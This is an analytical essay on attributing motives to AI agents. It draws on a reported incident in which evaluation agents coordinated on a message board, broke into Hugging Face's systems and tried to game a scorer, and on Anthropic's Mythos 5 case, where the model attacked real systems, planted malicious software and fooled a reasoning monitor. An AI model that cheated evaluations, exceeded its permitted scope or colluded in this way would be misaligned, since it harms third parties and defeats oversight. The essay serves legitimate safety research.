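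The July runs contain both patterns. One agent promised to run a risky test and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it was poisoned and that the result would save hundreds. The first agent appears to have agreed, citing fairness as well as the benefit to many others, though the investigators did not confirm that it ran the test. But the first agents to collect information about the scorer volunteered without being recruited, and 49903 weighed the benefit to the group before pulling out.

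Agents may also cooperate because they recognise copies of themselves. *Liquid intelligence*, another LessWrong post, cites experiments with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Models cooperated much more when they knew they were playing against themselves, and the post reports its own replication with GPT Sol. One could test this explanation by telling some agents that the others on the board run a different company's model. If recognition matters, those agents should help less, even if the requests and benefits stay the same.

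### Answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published reports on 26 August that described the motive differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack had more to do with learning how the scorer worked than with stealing answers. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and their agreement did not cover assessing it.

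If the agents attacked Hugging Face to get answers, those without an answer should have been the most eager to join, and agents should have lost interest once they had one. If they attacked it to understand the scorer, having an answer should have made little difference to their interest. They should also have valued any material that showed how scoring worked, and lost interest if Hugging Face had none.

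The timing suggests that the agents were targeting the scorer rather than the answer keys. About two days before the attack escalated, they could already produce the answer to any task and had confirmed that the method worked. Before the investigation, Cotra thought they were trying to steal the answer keys (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

The agents' stated reasons are consistent with this. An analysis agent examined the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled every reason it found, so one agent could have several.

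| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose a main motive for each of the 100 agents, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and chains of thought may not reveal an agent's real reasons. Taken at face value, the labels still give OpenAI's account some support, since 89 of the agents showed interest in solutions or earlier runs.

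Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a solution. An ExploitGym answer is a short piece of data that an agent retrieves to prove it has broken into the target. A worked solution would show how to reach that data through the permitted vulnerability, which would satisfy even the check that the agents imagined, so an agent that already had the answer could still want one. This reading explains why agents searched Hugging Face for records of similar tasks, and OpenAI reports that they downloaded a private archive from a related benchmark.

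But many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no worked solution to steal. For these agents, the scorer is the better explanation. OpenAI's account may fit some of the others. It also fits what the company saw during training, when most cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code.

Researchers could test which motive is at work by giving agents the correct answer and showing half of them the code of a scorer that checks the method. Seeing the code should give agents that mainly want to know how the scorer works less reason to break into other systems to find out, while agents looking for a worked solution should keep searching as before. Showing them code without such a check would be less informative, because both kinds of agent could submit the answer and stop.

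### The agent that declined

One agent came across evidence of the attack, reasoned that it was malicious and decided to stay away. An interpreter can say this agent wanted to avoid doing wrong more than it wanted to pass. But if it ran the same model as the others, the difference must have come from what it had read or from chance. If 700 identical agents each had a 1% chance of refusing, about seven would refuse on average.

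Some agents that took part also ruled out certain actions. One had obtained the means to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines but held back on ethical grounds, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and first asked the board whether anyone objected. An agent called 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), even though it had itself found the stolen credentials that helped start the attack. The email was never sent.

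"It wanted to pass at any cost" is therefore false of at least some of the attackers. An interpreter could say that they cared about passing and also, less strongly, about not deceiving or harming people. That describes them better, but it does not explain why they found it acceptable to break into a company but not to send a polite email. Such restraint was also rare. More typically, an agent recognised that the attack was out of scope and concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

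### The same events as goal-directed behaviour

Breaking into Hugging Face was probably not the agents' goal in the behavioural sense. The most active organiser on the board sent agents to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the evaluation. When they found no connection, the organiser seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. When agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, other agents were already working against OpenAI's systems again.

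Getting a cheat past the scorer fits better as the group's objective. The group worked on several different ways of doing this at the same time, and hundreds of agents switched to Hugging Face when it looked more promising. In the security section of its report, OpenAI nonetheless writes that the agents "successfully completed its objectives", where "its" refers to the collective. They largely succeeded if the objective was to gain access to computer systems, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they had fooled the scorer by 13 July.

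It matters as much whether the agent is scored on its own goal or the group's. Suppose an agent has the answer and must either submit it or run a test that will ruin its task. If it always runs the test, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it a signed score of −0.69, the minimum, for passing its own task and +0.69, the maximum, for providing the group with information. The first score would puzzle anyone who did not know that the agent expected to fail.

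The time at which most agents stopped also doesn't measure their persistence, because someone or something ended their runs and nobody knows how much longer they would have continued. An observer who ignored this might conclude that they gave up on 12 July.

### The same events as rates

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack. About 58% of all the agents that used the board took part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, 3.5% of them took part. Each percentage counts all or most of the same roughly 700 attackers, but as a share of a different group. A developer deciding whether to leave a message board within reach of its agents needs the 90% figure, while the 3.5% figure is closer to the risk from starting another run.

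The 90% figure does not show that the board caused agents to attack. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they may already have been more willing than others to attack. To measure the board's effect, an experimenter would have to show it to randomly chosen agents. The rise in participation is more informative. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them demonstrated a way into Hugging Face's systems, and most of the rest joined within hours. This suggests that agents were waiting for a workable opportunity, or at least readily took one.

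A search of all the transcripts also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none that did so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell, so an interpreter who said they were protecting their chance of passing might be wrong about them. Their reasoning suggests that developers should give agents a clear way to report problems.

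### What anyone could have predicted in June

By the end of June 2026, OpenAI had records of agents leaving each other messages without permission, both in training and in an earlier ExploitGym run. The company erased the earlier message board on 6 July and restarted its evaluations the next day. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. Anyone who had compiled a policy-level description from the earlier runs would have had good reason to expect this. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time. Nobody could have used the same records to estimate the rate of mass attacks on Hugging Face's own systems, since OpenAI describes none before July.

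Someone using the intentional stance could have expected agents to cheat on impossible tasks, but to predict that they would continue after they had the answer, would have needed to know what the agents believed about the scorer. The paper and the instructions were available beforehand, so an attentive interpreter could have guessed this. Concern for other agents was also possible. In April, Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reported on a study in which agents acted to keep other bots from being deleted, even when this conflicted with their assigned task. Saving a bot from deletion is still quite different from ruining one's own test to help hundreds of others cheat.

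If agents want to pass their own tasks, we would expect them to find the permitted solution to a solvable task, submit it and stop. A behavioural account that describes agents as directed at passing predicts that they will pass, but not how, unless the goal includes the limits. Earlier misconduct rates, broken down by difficulty, could have shown whether agents misbehaved less on solvable tasks. OpenAI later found that unsolved tasks dominated the board, which fits that pattern, but some agents solved their tasks and helped anyway, which does not fit a simple desire to pass.

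The predictions in this table are reconstructions made after the event, with knowledge of what happened.

| Vocabulary | What it predicted | What it missed | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance, with the desire to pass one's own task | Agents with impossible tasks would join and would continue as long as they expected a check on their method; agents with solvable tasks would solve them and stop | Help from agents with nothing to gain; the agent that declined; the veto on the email | How much depends on a false belief that the interpreter may learn of only afterwards |
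| Behavioural goal-directedness towards passing | Agents would change methods when blocked and stop once they could pass | Days of further work when a pass was available; tests that ruined an agent's own task | The choice of outcome, and whether it belongs to one agent or the group |
| Policy-level description, from earlier runs | Unauthorised messages would return when similar evaluations resumed | The attack on Hugging Face, for which there was no earlier rate | Why agents continued, and what their different methods had in common |

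## What chains of thought and model internals add

Investigators learned of the July agents' false belief about the scorer by reading chains of thought. Reading such text may go beyond a behavioural description, depending on how the reader uses it.

Suppose an agent writes some reasoning z before it takes an action a. Its policy produces both, so

π(a | h) = Σ_z π(z | h) · π(a | h, z),

where h is everything the agent had seen beforehand. A purely behavioural definition needs only the left side, the probability of each action. Someone who reads chains of thought also learns about the two factors on the right, which are what the agent tends to write and how its actions depend on what it has written.

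A reader can treat an agent's written reasoning as more behaviour to explain. "The agent usually wrote that its surroundings were simulated" is a policy-level sentence and implies nothing about what the agent believed. A reader who treats the reasoning as testimony, and concludes that the agent did believe this, has gone beyond a purely behavioural description and needs grounds for thinking that the agent reports its beliefs accurately. Reasoning can also be part of the process that causes the action. If replacing the reasoning with different text changes the action, the reasoning influenced the action, whether or not it was sincere.

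### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Anthropic withdrew a conclusion about what its Claude models believed when they attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the four incidents, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's first report, published on 30 July 2026, covered three of the incidents and concluded that the models attacked because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In a longer assessment in September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements.

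In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic examined the run in several ways.

| Method | Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The agent described what it saw as simulated 72% of the time and as real 1% of the time, and otherwise ignored the question | Its written reasoning treated the internet as simulated |
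| Showing the same outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems | The model could recognise the evidence |
| Asking about harm, with or without a promise that operators would not read the answer | 27% of answers acknowledged possible real harm with the promise, 13% without it | Its answers depended on more than the evidence |
| Replaying the run from just before it settled on the upload, with added signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but took the harmful action in about 45% either way | Doubt alone did not deter it |

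The contrast between 1% and 79% is partly due to the method, because the fresh copies had to classify every output and the agent in the incident did not. Even among the outputs it did classify, the agent called only about 1.5% real. Unlike the copies, it had also been told by its operators that it had no internet access. This gave it a reason to assume at first that it was in a simulation, but not to keep treating contrary evidence as confirmation.

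Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the agent had settled on the upload, up to 88% of the answers were yes. The share had fallen to roughly 15% by action 250 of about 1,880, and it was near zero when the agent published the software. Later, the software running the agent replaced the record of the run with a summary, as it does when a run outgrows the amount of text a model can read. The share then jumped to about 40%. The summary contained no new evidence about the internet, so the volume of the agent's earlier reasoning had probably influenced the answers.

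One line of text did stop the original plan. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the agent was connected to a live machine on the public internet, it never continued with the upload by the same route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. An interpreter using the intentional stance can make sense of this. Let V be the value the agent places on finishing the task, H the weight it gives to harming a real system, and p the probability it assigns to the system being real. It should continue if

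V > pH.

An agent that continues when p is 0.5 and stops when p is 1 must have an H between V and 2V. On this reading, Mythos 5 cared somewhat about real harm, but not enough to stop when it was seriously unsure whether the harm was real.

Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if three more turns of its own activity followed. A rational agent would not forget the rules in three turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the agent continues because it has been continuing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose considered a similar explanation for the runaway additions in their balancing tasks. In the replays with later turns, the record also showed the agent carrying on after the reminder, and it may have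 followed that example.

### Similar acts, different reasons

Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model also attacked real systems. An observer who saw only the commands might have described all three agents in the same way, but their chains of thought were quite different. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and the agent could reach it from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

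The research model lost access to its assigned target when the test environment shut the target down. It then spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed the run from that point and supplied the opening of the model's reasoning. The model stood down in every replay where the opening stated that the surroundings were real, in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, and in none where the opening stated that the surroundings were simulated. These figures are estimates of π(a | h, z) for different texts z, and show that the written conclusion influenced the action.

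They do not show that the model would reliably reach the right conclusion. Without a supplied opening, it stood down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its restraint in the original run may have been lucky. In a further experiment, Anthropic changed the instructions to give the model an approved way to end the task if the environment failed, and the model used it every time within four turns of learning that its target had gone. The agent also attacked other systems, but it originally had no approved way to give up, so "It was determined to finish" would be a poor description of it.

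In these experiments, investigators used the chains of thought to form hypotheses about what each agent might be responding to, then tested them by changing what the agent read. These tests are behavioural because they compare the agent's actions under different inputs. An investigator can therefore use a chain of thought without assuming that it truthfully reports the agent's reasoning.

### When the answer and the action disagree

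Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test. Agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs (21%) in which the model's actions affected real people and organisations. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

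In the most severe run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a stranger, whom it called a "persona". Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed this run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that have reached that point, so it does not conflict with the 21% for whole runs.

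Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model's mistaken statements about the maintainer explained the attack. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary from which the agent resumes its work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the agent continue, with simulated responses to its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

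After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and action.

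An agent that answers correctly and attacks anyway might know about the harm and not care, or it might not consider the harm until somebody asks. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the remaining runs, the chain of thought is better evidence that the model did not consider the harm than that it did not care, although models do not write down everything that influences them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to recognise harm when answering questions but not during long, difficult tasks. If so, an agent's answer to a question is weak evidence of the belief it acts on while working.

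Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the idea of a simulation. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to continue shapes the conclusion.

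A model might well learn from many simulated tests to assume that every test is simulated, and this habit could also produce one-sided errors. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could reverse the incentive with a task that permits work on a real system but forbids any on a simulated copy. A model that reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task should then start giving bad reasons for calling things real, while a model with a fixed habit should keep calling them simulated.

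Whichever explanation is right, taking such reasoning at face value is risky. Anthropic tested monitors that read chains of thought for signs of recklessness or sabotage, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 upload because the agent's reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was at risk.

### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a large set of numbers called activations. These provide evidence that no purely behavioural definition captures, because two networks could have the same policy, and so the same MEG score, while computing their actions differently.

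Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary text. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This might mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive. The tool also described some of the model's later answers as building a justification for continuing, but this may only reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless.

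*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) tested an agent on a task with known right answers. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with six wall densities. The agent tried ten grids of each size and density ten times each, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The researchers compared its moves with the shortest routes.

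The agent made more wrong moves on larger grids and on those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not just favouring a direction. In the tests with a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time.

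The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes could recover a rough map, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The map and the longer plans were clearer in the activations before the model wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, the activations contained more information about the next move.

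Such a map helps explain mistakes. Suppose the goal is to the north and the agent goes east. The agent could be indifferent to the goal, distracted, or wrong about where the goal is. If the probe places the goal to the east, the move looks like a sensible attempt based on a false belief. The study found that the agent's actions were broadly consistent with its decoded maps, so some moves that look poor on the real grid make sense on the decoded one. Probes for plans also help show whether an agent that moves correctly is planning ahead or just choosing one good step at a time.

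The researchers chose the goal square and trained a probe to locate it, so the probes did not discover what the agent was pursuing. An agent trying to avoid that square would also need to represent its location, so we need the agent's movements as well as the decoded map to tell whether it is inclined toward the square or away from it. The grid is also far simpler than the July agents' surroundings, because the agent could see all of it and nobody had to guess what a scorer might check.

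### A classifier for goals

Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness itself. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained some models with rare feedback (a sparse signal) and others with frequent feedback (a dense signal). The idea is that a model with little feedback has to organise its behaviour around a distant outcome. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their activations, and treated resemblance to the sparsely trained group as a sign of goal-directedness.

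Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such methods avoid some problems of behavioural measures, since researchers do not have to write down a utility function or calculate the best policy. They object that the choice of examples still depends on a definition of a goal. The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of models, and the researchers only assume that this difference reflects having a goal. If sparse training also makes models less confident, the classifier may be detecting low confidence. The problem of granularity also remains, since the label "goal-directed" does not specify a goal.

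The classifier also depends on people's choices, but it could still be useful if its labels predict behaviour, just as a thermometer calibrated by people is useful because its readings predict when water will boil. If the models it labels goal-directed were better at finding new routes when researchers blocked the old ones, including models trained quite differently from the examples, then the label would provide information beyond how a model was trained.

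### From an internal state to a motive

If researchers did find a state in an agent's activations that seemed to be about passing, they could argue from it to a motive as follows:

1. The state represents passing.
2. Altering the state alters the agent's actions in ways that make passing more or less likely.
3. It has this influence across many situations and methods, in combination with what the agent takes to be true.
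4. A state that does all this is a desire to pass.
5. If the state produced a particular act, the agent did that act because it wanted to pass.

Activations contain much information that the network never uses, so a successful probe is not enough to show representation. Cases where the agent is mistaken provide better evidence. If the probed state appears whenever the agent is about to submit an answer that it wrongly expects to pass, and is absent when it wrongly expects to fail, then the state tracks the agent's expectations and not just the facts. But an expectation of passing is a belief, and an agent could have it without caring about the result.

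To show that an internal state influences an agent, researchers have to change the agent's activations and see what it does. Reading the activations, as Anthropic did with its autoencoder, cannot show this. Anthropic's replays did test causes, but they changed the text the model read. Neither the replays nor the February study's finding that maps and moves agree shows that an internal state representing passing steered an agent. Li and colleagues (2023), cited in the February study, ran such a test on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. However, a large enough change to the activations may make an agent worse at everything, and it will then pass less often whatever its goal. Researchers can check for this by making equally large changes in random directions, and by testing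 whether the altered agent is still competent at other tasks.

To count as a desire, the state must also have a broad influence on behaviour. A state that makes an agent retry a failed command will often help it pass, but it could be a narrow habit. If the state is a desire, the methods it promotes should change as the agent learns which ones lead to a pass. Testing for this would also help to separate the desire from beliefs about the scorer, because showing the agent the scorer's code should change those beliefs but not the desire.

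Experiments alone cannot establish that such a state is a desire, because someone who thinks wanting involves feeling something could accept every experimental result and still deny that the agent wants to pass. Fodor would have wanted such experimental evidence, while Dennett did not require it.

An agent can also have a desire and act for another reason. A man may want to inherit his aunt's money but visit her because he enjoys her company. To explain a particular act by the desire to pass, investigators would have to replay the run with that state suppressed and find the act much less likely. They would need many replays because an agent may stop or continue by chance, as the research model's 5.5% shows.

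Calling an agent "desperate" would need even more evidence. The word suggests that something builds up as attempts fail and pushes the agent towards riskier methods. If researchers found such a state and reduced it, the agent should return to safer methods or give up earlier, but it should still take any easy, permitted way to pass that it finds.

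## Arguments for and against motive words

Researchers disagree about whether to use a word like "desperate" for an AI agent before they have such evidence. Some think motive words mislead both the public and the researchers who use them. Others reply that a report without these words is harder to understand and may be less accurate.

### Names that assume the answer

In the 1970s, AI programmers often named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to build, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed this habit and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his advice to call the program's main loop "G0034" and then see whether you can convince anyone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

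The argument's premises are that a name is no evidence that the program has the ability it describes, and that people who read the name, especially the programmer, tend to treat it as evidence anyway. Mitchell extends the point to tests, arguing that a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title may measure something much narrower.

McDermott's rule would exclude measurements named after motives from an incident report. An investigator who counts an agent's retries should not label the count "determination" without showing that it measures determination. The same applies to "goal-directedness", since a marble in a bowl can get the top score on a measure with that name.

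The rule applies less directly to "the agent wanted to pass", because nobody gave that name to a part of the model. Observers chose the word after seeing what the agent did. But *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes a related point from 1997 by the computer scientist Phil Agre, who wrote that the practical purpose of AI is to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". If builders aim for this, the ease of telling a story about motives is poor evidence that the story is true. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of motives, and agents often write their reasoning in the first person. Observers could probably tell a fluent story about what an agent wanted whether or not it was true, so the story needs to predict something new, as Dennett required in the case of the lectern.

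### When shorthand stops being harmless

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, has no objection to saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. Everyone understands this as shorthand, and nobody tells a mail server to try harder. Shanahan argues that the excuse no longer covers language models:

1. A language model on its own only predicts how a text is likely to continue.
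2. A system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can check them against the world and revise them.
3. Shorthand is acceptable only while nobody reads more into it than it can bear.
4. Language models are so convincing that people do read more into it.

He concludes that AI researchers should avoid using words like "believes" and "thinks" carelessly, including when they talk to policymakers and the media. A writer who followed this advice could report that the July agents' reasoning repeatedly described the scorer checking their method, and that their actions fitted this description, but would not state flatly that the agents believed the check would happen.

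The mail server example shows how much has changed, because people now do tell language models to try harder. Sometimes it works, as it did with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the block-building tasks. This supports Shanahan's fear that users no longer treat such talk as a figure of speech. It also partly excuses them, because treating the model as capable of effort led to a correct prediction.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says he was asking when words like "belief" are appropriate, and he thinks they become more so as a system gains ways to act and find things out. He rejects some readers' interpretation that models are "just" text predictors and can never have beliefs. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look before answering. A simple chatbot cannot, but an agent that opens a folder to see whether a file exists is doing something similar.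 By this standard, "believed" suits the July agents better than it suited the chatbots of 2022. It suits Mythos 5 less well, since that agent kept describing its surroundings as simulated as contrary evidence accumulated, though people also cling to beliefs in this way.

### Is malicious intent a nonsensical notion?

After the July incident, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the stronger claim that malicious intent is "a nonsensical notion" for language models, given their "static architecture". In his account, the model suggested an odd plan, the harness carried it out, and the real problem was OpenAI's carelessness.

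"Static" presumably means that the weights do not change during a run. If so, the argument also assumes that a system cannot form an intention unless its weights change. But what an agent does also depends on the text it has read and written so far. Vaid's agents had fixed weights, yet they cheated far more often after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. The July agents developed plans over several days and kept them in messages and notes. Fixed weights could also hold a lasting tendency that the model acquired in training. Newport's claim is more plausible for a model without a harness, which does nothing until software runs it, but such a model could not have entered Hugging Face's systems.

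We can also describe what malice would look like. An agent that wanted to hurt Hugging Face should have continued even when this no longer helped with its task. But the most active organiser seemed to lose interest once agents found no connection between Hugging Face and the evaluation. This counts against malice, and if evidence can count against a claim, the claim is not nonsensical. Newport was probably right that the agents had no malicious intent, but the evidence for this is their behaviour, not their architecture. He also found it hard to avoid such vocabulary himself, calling the plan "rational" and writing that the harness "dutifully" attempted it.

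### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange, and he may simply have learned that making signs brings treats.

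Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the scheming studies: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and exaggerated interpretations. According to one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In other experiments, models that had to choose between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down sometimes kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but then gets information that another is better. If its responses are inconsistent there too, the shutdown result may only show that models respond inconsistently to conflicting instructions.

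Summerfield and colleagues object that motive words often require more than the experiment has shown. An agent deceives someone only if it misleads them while privately representing the truth, and it pretends only if it keeps an identity of its own apart from the one it is acting out. Researchers who have observed only the outward behaviour should therefore be wary of saying that an agent is deceiving or pretending. Summerfield and colleagues still accept that such terms can be part of a reasonable description.

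To meet these standards, an incident report that quoted a striking piece of reasoning would have to state how often similar reasoning occurred. It would call a harmless-looking label on malicious code "false", and would call it "deceptive" only with evidence that the agent represented what the code really did. It would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as agents copying one another, before mentioning a desire. Wijk and colleagues partly met the first requirement by having the stated reasons of 100 agents counted. They had no comparison group, so they could do little to rule out simpler explanations.

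### The reply from scheming researchers

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers replied online, accepting that claims about how often models misbehave need control conditions but defending the use of single cases to refute a general rule. For example, one violation is enough to disprove "this model always follows its specification".

The researcher strongly opposed avoiding motive words, arguing that they are the most suitable words and that avoiding them would make papers much harder for lay readers to follow, with essentially no scientific benefit. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. The researcher replied that if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, it is appropriate to describe those beliefs and desires. Users mostly deal with the default assistant character, so its safety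 matters a great deal.

Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a character's desires do not predict what the actor does offstage. This is a serious limitation of motive words when researchers ask a model to play a role in an invented company scandal. It matters less for an agent with tools, because its commands run on real computers whatever character the model is playing. If the agent enters a company's systems, the effects on the company are the same whether the model or only the character wanted to get in.

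Another commenter argued that nobody can define strategic deception without mentioning beliefs, because the deceiver tries to make someone else believe what it does not believe itself. Summerfield and colleagues use a similar definition. The two sides therefore agree on what the term means but disagree on how much evidence its use requires. The commenter also conceded that it is hard to design experiments to establish such beliefs.

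### Morgan's canon and what it can cost

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for the study of animals, now known as Morgan's canon, that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. He later added that the rule allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty. Applying the rule to an AI agent would mean preferring the simpler explanation, "training rewarded persistence", to "it wanted to pass" until there is independent evidence that the agent has desires.

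The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists who applied such caution ignored the opposite error. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see in animals the traits they share with us. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour, because otherwise evolution must have produced it in two different ways.

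De Waal's argument depends on common descent, so it does not carry over to language models. Their link to us is that they learned from human writing, which could have given them human-like processes or only human-like output. Even for apes, the inference is open to dispute. Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* quotes the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, who hypothesised that the social behaviour we share with chimpanzees came first and that humans later evolved the ability to understand it in terms of mental states.

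However, too much caution has led researchers to overlook complex cognition in animals. Asterisk's *Are we smart enough to know how smart AIs are* describes how behaviourists studied lever-pressing while naturalists attributed sophisticated behaviour in the wild to instinct, so neither group looked for beliefs or intentions. Researchers have since found complex cognition in primates, crows, parrots, octopuses and honeybees. The neurobiologist Gilestro describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit a performance is impressive but dismiss it as imitation. If they can dismiss any performance this way, no behaviour could prove them wrong.

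A report on over-pursuit can list hundreds of forbidden actions, explain each one separately, for example as a copied message or a habit of retrying, and still miss what connects them. "The agents were trying to get a cheat past the scorer" connects them in one sentence. It also gives developers a reason to watch for other ways of reaching the same result, which a list of past methods does not. Morgan's canon doesn't clearly favour the list, because a single goal may be a simpler explanation than hundreds of separate habits. The claim about the scorer could be wrong, but nobody will test it unless someone writes it down.

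### Cautious words also make claims

*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) objects to a journalist's statement that ChatGPT can lie, and calls its supposed lies malfunctions. But "malfunction" implies that the system failed to work as built, and a model that writes a likely but false sentence may be working as built. The word also suggests that errors are unrelated to what would help the model. If most of an agent's errors give it a reason to continue, "malfunction" explains them poorly.

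*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an OECD entry on the July incident, blames a "malfunction" but also says the models broke in "to cheat". The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. "Malfunction" suggests a breakdown, while "to cheat" suggests a purpose. "Malfunction" fairly describes the failure of the isolation that was supposed to contain the agents, but it fits the agents badly because they changed methods when something blocked them.

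"It only did what it was told" implies that the instructions covered the act, which one can check by reading them. The July instructions did not cover it, because they limited the agents to one vulnerability. The phrase also implies that different instructions would have prevented the behaviour. They often would, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when researchers told it not to. Summerfield and colleagues consider mere instruction-following much less worrying than scheming, so a writer who uses the phrase also suggests that the behaviour is less worrying.

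Other cautious terms have similar problems. *Against LLM reductionism* argues that "pattern matching" and "look-up tables" are bad descriptions of language models. A look-up table, for instance, has no answer for an input it does not contain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a model's conversation as "pretend play", following Shanahan's suggestion that models play roles. But Summerfield and colleagues object to the word "pretending" as an unproven claim about the model's mind, because a model may have no identity of its own behind the role.

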